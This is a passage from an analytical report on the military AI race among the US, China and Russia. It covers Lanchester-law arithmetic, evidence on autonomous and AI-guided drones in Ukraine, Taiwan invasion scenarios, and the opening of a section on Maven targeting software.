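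The new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin work in late 2027, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. Its start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*. The United States clearly intends to build the force that the massed autonomous weapons scenario requires, but that force does not yet exist.

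### Chinese doctrine and purchases

Chinese strategists expect warfare to become "intelligentised", meaning that AI would shape how forces observe, decide and strike. They distinguish this from "informatised" warfare, which relies on data networks and precision weapons. China has published no strategy devoted to military AI (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025, *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*). Its 2015 and 2019 military strategies briefly mention intelligentisation as the direction in which warfare is changing. Its current strategic guidelines still describe war as informatised, and they direct the armed forces towards Taiwan and the South China Sea. The Communist Party and military leadership choose these terms, so a change of wording in the guidelines would be a more meaningful signal than articles about AI warfare, however many are published.

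China's 2017 national AI plan is more ambitious, but it is mostly about the economy. It calls for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It endorses "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, but lists no weapons.

*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) says that China's armed forces aim to achieve basic modernisation by 2035 and become a world-class military by the middle of the century. In 2020 the Communist Party added a nearer goal for 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). American officials have said that President Xi Jinping told the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by then, though such an order would not mean that he had decided to attack. The three goals set no measurable standard for AI, so even if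 AI fell short of every expectation, no one could prove that China had missed them.

Purchases are more informative. PLA units publish some of their procurement notices, and in 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET searched about 66,000 records from 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment, many of them with private technology companies, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts covered autonomous vehicles as well as fairly routine work, such as analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would fail. Public notices omit secret purchases, and sellers may describe ordinary software as intelligent. The estimate is also too old to measure current spending, and it cannot be meaningfully compared with the American drone request because the two sums cover different things.

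Chinese companies and researchers have made many claims about their military AI. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes work on coordinating drones with four-legged "robot wolves". The state arms company Norinco unveiled an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A research team with military funding announced that its software had designed warship electrical systems with complete accuracy, a claim that any engineer should doubt. None of this equipment has been used in a war. The report repeats an earlier Brookings judgement that outsiders cannot tell with high confidence how mature China's autonomous weapons are or how many it has fielded.

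### Russian plans and wartime production

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. Its defence ministry approved a concept for military AI in 2022, and Russia made AI a priority of its arms programme for 2027 to 2033. Puranen and Kukkola, who document this history, also find that before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many Russian military theorists thought that armed struggle was losing its central place in war and that information could achieve effects like those of nuclear weapons. The invasion turned into a long conventional war of artillery and drones. The theorists' journal articles were a poor guide to that war, although the Russian armed forces had continued to plan for conventional and nuclear conflict.

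Russia's actions since 2022 are therefore better evidence. In 2025 it set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Steckler reports that Russia, like Ukraine, makes millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly small drones that a pilot steers through a video link. Russia's battlefield software is modest and specialised. Grantland and colleagues describe two programs: Glaz, which extracts a target's coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates how to aim artillery at it. In 2025 Russia began collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale to improve its tactics.

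Sanctions have not stopped Russian drone production. Manufacturers use cheap Chinese components and buy American Nvidia processors from grey-market dealers. They pay low wages and have coerced young African women into assembling drones. Russia can evidently build many drones, but it would struggle if China cut off the parts, which gives Beijing some influence over how long Russia can fight.

### How rivals describe each other

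The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the American intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment on March 18. It gives AI far more prominence than the previous two editions did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They say China is adopting AI at scale, helped by its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They also note that AI has influenced targeting in recent wars and warn that autonomous systems need careful engineering before wide deployment.

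The agencies' secret sources are a reason to take their conclusions seriously. But the public version of their assessment leaves out most of the evidence and comes from one of the competitors. Its omissions may also be political. In 2024 intelligence officials spoke at length about AI in election interference, but the 2026 assessment does not meaningfully discuss it. Defense One notes that in the meantime the Trump administration and its party dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. European officials still describe the threat as growing. The omission is therefore poor evidence that influence operations have become less dangerous.

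Qi, who teaches at Peking University, argues that the United States is speeding up military AI to preserve its advantage on future battlefields. Qi considers the rivalry worse than a security dilemma because each side wants to use AI to change the balance in its favour as well as to protect itself. Qi worries most about nuclear weapons. If AI helped the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, Qi writes, destroying them would become "both a possibility and a temptation", and the weaker side might feel pressure to fire first. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it would be the weaker side.

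Qi is one academic writing on a website about US-China relations, where Chinese scholars stay close to official positions. He repeats Beijing's assurance that it does not want an arms race, but concedes that neither country is willing to look weak. He also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as evidence of American restraint. That restraint may not last, because the White House required an update of the directive by September 2026 and Hegseth's strategy requires all existing AI guidance to match its emphasis on speed.

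### Obstacles to adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, divides the obstacles to fielding autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The study draws on interviews and Steckler's own service, so it is better at showing how each obstacle works than at measuring its size.

Industry may be the hardest problem for the United States to fix. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told CNN that making drone components in the United States without Chinese parts costs a hundred times as much. A war with China would cut off those parts when the United States needed them most. American labour is also expensive. A worker at one Ukrainian drone company earns about $500 a month,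 while a comparable American earns more than $5,000.

Bureaucracy caused much of Replicator's trouble. The programme had no budget of its own and used money from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition. Culture can be just as hard to change. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, although the Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their drones behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the scheme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persevering with it.

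Steckler sees testing as an obstacle to adoption but would keep it. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Such delays are frustrating, but the Pentagon went too far the other way in 2025 when it cut its testing office's staff by 74 percent. Too little testing can also slow adoption, because people in combat avoid equipment they do not trust. In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks postponed an AI software update to avoid discovering its effects during combat.

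The remaining obstacles are just as ordinary. Small drones cannot carry the computing power that the best models need, and units need training and rules for sharing the airspace. Congress protects old weapons that provide jobs, and commanders have to approve the use of force. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects all of Hegseth's latest initiatives, including the one on drones, to take a long time.

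One exception is SpektreWorks, a small company that won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. American forces were using it in combat within a year. A Ukrainian drone won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, beating the American entries by a wide margin. A pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable, which prevents jamming, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Steckler thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

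A total war would remove many of these obstacles, as it did in Ukraine, but Steckler doubts that factories, supply chains and doctrine could change in time. Decision-support software spreads more easily because it doesn't require building airframes, so American forces could rely on machine advice in a crisis years before they had a swarm capable of winning the war that followed.

Software creates a different vulnerability because the military depends on a few private companies for it. The Pentagon wants the latest models within 30 days, which makes it hard for it to risk disputes with their developers. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy conflicted with Anthropic's demand for safeguards against the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Maven targeting software already used Anthropic's model, Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products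 from contractors' weapons software, then reversed the ban. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without those safeguards, and each faced criticism and resignations.

The PLA has similar problems. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defence experts worried about a shortage of useful military data, unreliable systems and inadequate testing. American export controls have pushed Chinese arms companies towards older chips. Grantland and colleagues consider this limit temporary, citing a plan to bring 70 percent of the chip supply chain into China by 2028, but China may miss that target. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and repeated purges of senior officers since 2023 probably give those who remain little reason to report failures.

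Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of combat data as an American advantage that no other military can copy. The advantage is smaller than it sounds. The manager of an Army AI project admitted in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technology chief said warships save only a tiny fraction of what their sensors record. China's clearest advantage is that its industry makes most of the world's drones.

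### Whether there is a race

US official documents treat military AI as a race, but *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for the best models, the most computing power and the most talented researchers, and Späth thinks the leader in these will have a decisive advantage in the struggle for global dominance. Other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the best, because open models, which anyone can download and adapt, have repeatedly closed most of the gap to the leading models within months. Russia belongs in this second group, and Groza, for example, does not need a frontier model to aim a howitzer.

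Späth's account of the first contest is less convincing. If followers keep catching up within months, it is unclear why China could not do the same, or what the leader would gain from such a short lead. Späth acknowledges that this pattern may end if companies learn to protect their models from imitation. Even then, Steckler's examples suggest that an army can have an excellent system for a decade without using it well.

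The race Hegseth describes also has no finish line and continues for the foreseeable future. That should weaken the motive for preventive war, because a government that is behind can still hope to catch up. But leaders who constantly talk about winning may persuade their rivals, and perhaps themselves, that one side's lead will be permanent.

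## Autonomous weapons in combat models and in Ukraine

The American plan to buy hundreds of thousands of drones rests on a belief that many cheap weapons can beat a few excellent ones. AI makes this more plausible, because a factory can copy flying software onto every airframe, while a pilot takes years to train. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) treats quantity against quality as one of four contests that AI could change, along with hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It recommends that American forces use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.

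### Lanchester's square law

The argument for mass draws on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. They describe a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Suppose side A has *A* units that each destroy *a* enemy units a minute, and side B has *B* units that each destroy *b*. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

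d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes both right-hand sides equal to −*abAB*. The two left-hand sides are therefore equal, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant for the whole battle. If this quantity is positive, side B runs out of units first. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

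RAND's historical example is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, which the researchers credit with about nine times the lethality of the American P-51D Mustang. Suppose 300 of the jets fought 900 Mustangs. If each Mustang destroyed 0.01 jets a minute, each jet would destroy 0.09 Mustangs a minute. In the first minute, the Mustangs would destroy 9 jets and the jets would destroy 27 Mustangs. Each side would lose 3 percent of its force, so the Mustangs would still outnumber the jets three to one. A threefold advantage in numbers therefore exactly cancels a ninefold advantage in quality. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that in this balanced case both forces dwindle towards nothing and neither wins.

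ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the researchers apply this to a future war between 300 superb autonomous jets, again with a ninefold advantage, and 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win and about 300 survive. ScienceBlog's writer says the swarm wins "every time", which is true in these equations because they don't include chance, but 950 is only slightly above the break-even number of 900. With 850 drones, the jets would win and keep about 100 aircraft.

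The same article describes the jets as killing nine drones for every jet lost, a different assumption that would reverse the result. In the battle above, the drones lose about 650 while destroying 300 jets, roughly two for one, because the outnumbered jets are under fire from so many opponents. At nine to one, the jets could destroy all 950 drones and lose 106 of their own. Something like this happens when aircraft meet in separate duels, or in a space so narrow that only a few can fight at once. Lanchester's second law, the linear law, covers such battles and defines strength as quality multiplied by numbers.

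The difference between the square and linear laws matters a great deal when comparing forces bought with the same budget. RAND's researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so a fixed budget buys 4.7 times as many robotic fighters. Under the square law, those numbers can offset a quality advantage of up to 4.7², or about 22 to 1, but under the linear law they can offset only 4.7 to 1. If each opposing aircraft is nine times as lethal, the robotic force wins under the square law and loses under the linear law.

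### Tests of the law's assumptions

The air war of 1945 is a poor test of either law, because the Americans outnumbered the German jets partly for reasons the equations omit. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Germany's supply of aviation fuel fell by more than 90 percent in six months once American bombers attacked its oil industry in strength. American pilots also learned to catch the jets during takeoff or landing, when the jets' speed didn't help them.

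A drone counts towards *A* only if it can reach the battle, has ammunition left and can still receive orders or operate without them. Range can matter more than numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm defending against another and finds that if the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a certain threshold, the attacking swarm becomes as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times its size, probably because the attackers can keep out of reach. A defender could hardly build enough extra drones to make up for that. The exact threshold depends on how the simulated drones fly and shoot, so it isn't a reliable figure for real weapons.

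War at sea fits Lanchester's continuous exchange of fire even less well, because ships launch missiles in bursts and try to shoot down those coming the other way. In 1995 Wayne Hughes of the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School proposed a model in which the number of ships disabled is the number of missiles that get past the defenses, divided by the number of hits needed to disable a ship. If ten ships can each stop ten missiles and two hits disable a ship, a salvo of 100 missiles does no damage, but a salvo of 120 lets 20 through and disables the whole fleet. This arithmetic underlies the fear of massed autonomous weapons. It gives a strong reason to build large numbers of them, provided that they arrive together and the defenders do not improve.

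Defenders usually improve. Germany launched more than 9,500 V-1 flying bombs at Britain, and according to the Hoover essay, the share the British intercepted rose from 60 to 90 percent over nine months. Because the share that got through fell from 40 to 10 percent, Germany would have needed four times as many V-1s to do the same damage. The essay uses the V-1 to argue for large numbers of cheap weapons over the costly V-2 rocket, and it has a good case on cost, but the same figures show how quickly a cheap weapon can lose value.

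### Hiding from the machines

Both of Lanchester's laws assume that there are targets to shoot at, so a force that hides well can win without matching the enemy's numbers. RAND's researchers expect AI to combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any team of analysts could. But they doubt it will lift the fog of war, because the other side can use AI to plan deception. They call such a planner a "fog of war machine", an idea that appeared in a 2019 War on the Rocks article. It would direct swarms of decoys, produce false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. It would also occasionally expose a real unit, so the enemy could not safely treat everything visible as fake.

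Decoys can be worth almost as much as weapons. Suppose the side with 850 drones in the earlier example also launches 850 decoys that the jets cannot tell from armed drones. The jets then waste half their shots, their ninefold advantage drops to 4.5, and about 640 armed drones would be enough to match them. The 850 armed drones, which would have lost without the decoys, now win comfortably, and the decoys need no weapons or good sensors.

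The researchers support their doubts by noting that fusing data from many sensors is "NP-hard", a term from computer science meaning that no known method always finds the best answer in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This supports their doubts less than it seems to, because a commander only needs a picture good enough to act on, which approximate methods often supply, and planning a perfect deception may be just as hard to compute. They also make a simpler and better argument, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

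China is preparing for this contest by training troops in "counter-AI warfare", according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). The troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's systems, and to notice when their own machines are wrong. It is unknown whether these methods would fool American software, and both sides have good reason not to disclose any evidence.

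AI looks less likely to change the balance of command between headquarters and front-line units. The researchers expect mission command to survive because AI would help both, but each would still know things the other did not.

### Why jamming made drones more autonomous

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap weapons used in large numbers. More than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and the army's monthly use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2025 rate comes to roughly 2.4 million drones a year, little more than half the production figure. The production figure may describe what the factories could make, or Ukraine may have stored or lost many drones.

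Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov has long championed drones and was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time. Drones also film what they hit, unlike artillery shells, so the true share could well be lower, though nobody seriously disputes that it is large.

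People steer most of these drones. The pilot of an FPV drone wears goggles that show video from its camera and sends commands back by radio. Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, after a visit to Ukraine, that an FPV drone is useless without this link, so both armies jam it. The link is most likely to fail in the last stretch of the flight, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammer, far from its pilot, and often so low that trees or hills block the signal.

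Terminal guidance gets the drone across that stretch. NDU Press (2026) describes the usual method, pixel-lock. The pilot flies to a point outside the jamming, marks the target in the camera's image and hands over control. Software then finds the same patch of pixels in each new frame and keeps the drone pointed at it. Expensive weapons have done this since the 1970s, but doing it on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars is new. The software typically takes over for the last several hundred metres, though one Ukrainian supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had extended its lock to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is only semi-autonomous.

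In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both armies as still trying to produce drones with machine vision on a large scale. In July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that AI targeting had spread to short-range FPV drones in 2025 and, in 2026, to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

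Neither army publishes what share of its drones have terminal guidance. NORDA has delivered more than 50,000 modules, enough for about 1 percent of Ukraine's annual output of FPV drones. Other companies make similar modules, so the real share must be higher, but equipping even a quarter of the fleet would take more than twenty suppliers of NORDA's size. "Everywhere" is probably accurate for the convoy routes Axe describes but an exaggeration for the front as a whole.

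The popularity of a rival solution, the fibre-optic cable, is a second sign that software has not simply beaten jamming, as both Axe and NDU Press suggest. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that drones trailing a cable make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) gave lower shares for the two armies as a whole in April, 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. A unit with reliable software would be unlikely to choose a drone that trails kilometres of glass fibre, though many soldiers may prefer the cable because it keeps a human in control until impact. AI guidance has no rival against targets such as a convoy 100 miles away, which a cable cannot reach.

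### Hit rates and who counted them

In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, a figure that GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats. The Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance, has a reported hit rate of more than 70 percent. It is made by a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the proposal on mutual assured AI malfunction. If both figures are right, an army would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of two or three.

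However, the comparison is weak because the first figure is an official's estimate for a whole army, while the second describes a single product that had flown about 1,000 missions. New equipment also tends to go first to the best crews, who would have hit more targets with any drone. A proper test would have the same crews attack similar targets under similar jamming, with the software switched on for half the flights. Neither army has published results from such a test.

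Russia's Lancet has a much longer record. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until its operator finds something worth hitting and then dives into it. www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) puts its success rate at 77.7 percent. The figure comes from LostArmour, a website that Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* calls pro-Russian:

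| LostArmour's count to January 2025 | Lancets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 738 | 26% |
| Target damaged | 1,444 | 51% |
| Result unconfirmed | 417 | 15% |
| Missed (the remainder) | 207 | 7% |

Only about a quarter of the Lancets in the table destroyed their targets. A bigger problem is that LostArmour works from strike videos, as an earlier tally in Isegoria's *The Lancet loitering munition is a standout success for Russia* makes clear, and a Lancet that Ukrainian gunners shoot down on the way rarely produces a video worth publishing. A Ukrainian defence adviser quoted by Isegoria said that his side shot down one or two a day. If that rate had held for the roughly 900 days the table covers, adding the missing 900 to 1,800 Lancets to the total would lower the hit rate to between 47 and 59 percent. The adviser had as much reason to exaggerate as LostArmour did, so this only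 roughly indicates how large the bias could be.

ZALA, which makes the Lancet, says that Russia has used more than 4,000 of them and that loitering munitions have destroyed more than 1,070 towed howitzers. At LostArmour's rate, 4,000 Lancets would have destroyed about 1,050 targets of all kinds. ZALA seems to be counting damaged howitzers as destroyed.

Oryx, a group that catalogues equipment losses by checking images, has made an independent count, but it has to use the same footage. Its *Hit or Miss* (2022) found that Russia had uploaded misses and strikes on obvious decoys along with its successes. It also noted that a warhead of 3 to 5 kilograms does not always destroy a target it hits directly. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026), one Ukrainian analyst says he thinks the videos explain most of the Lancet's reputation. He calls American HIMARS rockets the more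 effective weapon of the time, although viewers could not watch them arrive.

None of this measures autonomy, since an operator picked the targets. Russia has worked on autonomy too. Its Tyuvik drone, which its developers said was entering serial production in May 2025, is meant to home in on a target after an operator has selected it. According to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in Murdoch (2026), *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, some of Russia's long-range Geran drones now compare camera images with stored Google map images, so jamming satellite signals no longer throws them off course so easily. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk missiles matched images of the ground in the 1980s. The technique is now cheaper,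 but it is used for navigation, not for selecting targets.

### Drones against drones

Russia has launched more than 50,000 Geran and similar drones at Ukraine since 2022, which makes this campaign the best available evidence on whether large numbers of cheap weapons overwhelm a defence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* finds that in December 2025 about 17 percent of all the drones reached their targets, or 28 percent if only strike drones are counted. These rates imply that nearly two in five of the drones were not strike drones. Most of those were decoys, so Russia was already using a crude form of the deception that RAND's researchers recommend.

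The Institute found that some of the largest attacks got a smaller share of their drones through, whereas Hughes's salvo model predicts that the largest attacks should get the largest share through. On days with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50 percent hit. In certain attacks, particularly very large ones and those that went deep into Ukraine, only 5 percent did. At those rates, 800 drones would score 40 hits and 150 drones would score nearly 70. Drones aimed at distant cities have to pass more defenders, and the biggest raids may have contained more decoys, so the pattern does not prove that sending more drones is counterproductive. It does show that Russia had not overwhelmed Ukraine's defences by launching hundreds of drones in a night.

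Part of the reason is that in August 2025 Ukraine added a cheap defense, small interceptor drones with human pilots, to the machine guns, jamming and missiles it had relied on. Varenikova (2026), reporting for the *New York Times* in June, writes that interceptors with AI terminal guidance had made dozens of strikes on Russian drones since November. A month later, StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) reported that one of these interceptors, the P1-Sun Long, destroyed its targets "nearly every time" because its software was trained on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. Both accounts can be right only if Ukraine had few of the AI versions or used them sparingly. Russia launches thousands of drones a month, so dozens of strikes in seven months amount only to a successful trial.

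Russia has responded by fitting its drones with jet engines to make them faster. In September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of the jet drones and that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on these and on loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). He based the spending figure on internal Russian documents, and he was asking allies for air defences at the time. If he is right, Russia is moving from the cheapest possible drones towards better, more expensive ones, which we would not expect if numbers alone mattered. Ukraine is already adapting to the new Geran-5. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports the first successes of robotic gun turrets against it, but not how often they miss.

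### How autonomous the drones are

AI in Ukraine mostly automates single tasks, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage or flying the last stretch to a target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. A National Guard programmer interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this "task-level autonomy".

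A few cases seem to go further. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that no human was guiding it, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, describes the evidence. The Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer of a type used to run image-recognition software.

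The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They do not show how it picked its target, because a missile flying to coordinates entered before launch would leave the same evidence. The key evidence on target selection is The Insider's report that the system had been trained to recognise propane tanks. A drone that attacks whatever propane tank it finds is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Ukraine handled all the physical evidence and benefits from the story, but the account is detailed and nothing in it is technically difficult.

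The drone also failed. It could not get around a building near the petrol station and blew up short of the tanks. The failure fits Horowitz's rule that autonomy works best in uncluttered surroundings.

The evidence for the earlier case, in which ten Ukrainian quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, is weaker than its fame suggests. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) traces the account to the manufacturer, who told *New Scientist* about a single test two years before. The drones were set to destroy everything they came across. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in the story, and the army would presumably have repeated the method if it had found it effective.

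Neither episode was clearly a swarm, a group whose members share information and divide the work among themselves. The drones over Zaporizhzhia used no radio, so they can't have coordinated that way, and were more like six separate weapons sent the same way. Better evidence of a swarm dates from September 2025, when Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) relayed reports of three Ukrainian drones deciding among themselves when and how to attack. The massed autonomous weapons scenario requires thousands, however, and sharing targets, avoiding collisions and keeping in touch under jamming all get harder as the number grows.

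### What carries over to Taiwan

The Ukrainian front is about 1,100 kilometres long and on land, so both armies can drive a van full of drones to within several kilometres of it. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the nearest point, which is too far for almost any FPV drone, though a middle-strike drone could cross. American forces have a harder problem because Guam, their main base on American soil in the region, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan.

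Distance has a severe effect under Lanchester's law because only aircraft present at the battle count. In an example with two fleets of equal size and quality, aircraft cruise at 800 kilometres an hour, fight for an hour per sortie and need four hours on the ground between sorties. An aircraft from Guam spends nearly seven hours travelling per sortie and is in the battle about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for one based 250 kilometres away on the Chinese coast. China would have twice as many aircraft in the fight at any moment, and so about four times the strength. Bases in Japan are much closer than Guam, but Chinese missiles can reach them.

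An older RAND study of an air war between the United States and China reached a similar conclusion. It gave American aircraft a 27-to-1 advantage in quality and found that China's greater numbers could still prevail. Under the square law, a numerical advantage of 5.2 to 1 is enough to cancel that advantage in quality. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, from an Australian think tank, argues that China would only need aircraft close enough in quality to American ones for its greater numbers to make up the difference.

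Defending Taiwan would also require larger payloads. A Lancet's warhead often leaves a howitzer repairable, and it would do little to a troopship. Sinking one takes a heavy missile, a torpedo or something like the explosive-laden boats with which Ukraine sank several Russian warships in the Black Sea. Those boats are the most encouraging precedent for Taiwan's defenders, although human operators steered them by satellite link. Small drones could still matter in the last few kilometres, against landing craft and soldiers on a beach, but their software would need data to learn its targets. Ukraine had collected 228 years' worth of drone video by 2024, according to Forces News, but it shows trucks, trenches and tanks, and nobody has a comparable library of Chinese landing ships under fire.

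Campaign wargames show where such weapons would fit. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a CSIS report by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes the best-known public series, in which players fought out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. The assumptions varied across the 24 runs, for example about whether Japan let the United States fight from its bases. Rules based on past battles and weapons data determined the result of each move, so umpires' judgment had less influence than in most wargames. Taiwan lost when it fought alone, but in most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, losing dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

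Autonomous swarms played little part in those games. The most valuable weapon was the expensive long-range anti-ship missile, which a bomber can launch from beyond the reach of Chinese defences. The United States used up its stock of the best type in about a week. This supports a version of the argument for mass, because American forces were short of weapons that could fly hundreds of kilometres and sink a ship, and a cheap drone that could do both would have been extremely useful. Millions of Ukrainian-style quadcopters would not have met that need. The games are weak evidence about AI itself, though, because the designers had no data on how autonomous weapons perform in a naval war and rightly did not make any up.

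*Lights Out?* (2025) reports 26 games that CSIS later ran about a blockade of Taiwan. Energy was Taiwan's weak point, and its natural gas ran out in about ten days. A blockade makes it important to find, follow and escort merchant ships for weeks. Uncrewed boats and aircraft suit this tedious work and would be useful to both China's inspectors and Taiwan's rescuers.

A third study, *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, focuses on drones. It recommends combining costly long-range drones with cheaper ones stored near Taiwan before a war. Storage is important because, the CSIS designers concluded, nobody could supply an island under attack the way allies have supplied Ukraine across its western border throughout the war. At the Ukrainian army's 2025 rate of use, Taiwan would need 200,000 small drones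 in its warehouses for every month it expected to fight.

China's drone industry makes it the country best placed to stockpile drones. Peter Layton of Griffith University in Australia, citing a 2025 RAND study of the lessons China has drawn from Ukraine, warns that a long war would favour China because American industry could not replace its losses quickly. If numbers do carry extra weight in combat, RAND's own advice to rely on mass suits Beijing better than Washington. The defenders' best answer is that an invasion depends on a limited number of large ships making a crossing that takes hours. If they can sink those ships, they do not need to match China drone for drone or win the battle overhead.

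## AI targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and American armed forces used decision-support systems to help draw up lists of people and places to attack, whereas a person chooses the target for most drones in Ukraine. The wars in Gaza and Iran are the best evidence so far of how officers behave when software generates more targets than they have time to study. The inadvertent escalation scenario begins with the same situation.

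### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, is usually called Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how it works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

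Maven first collects data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and put the data on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

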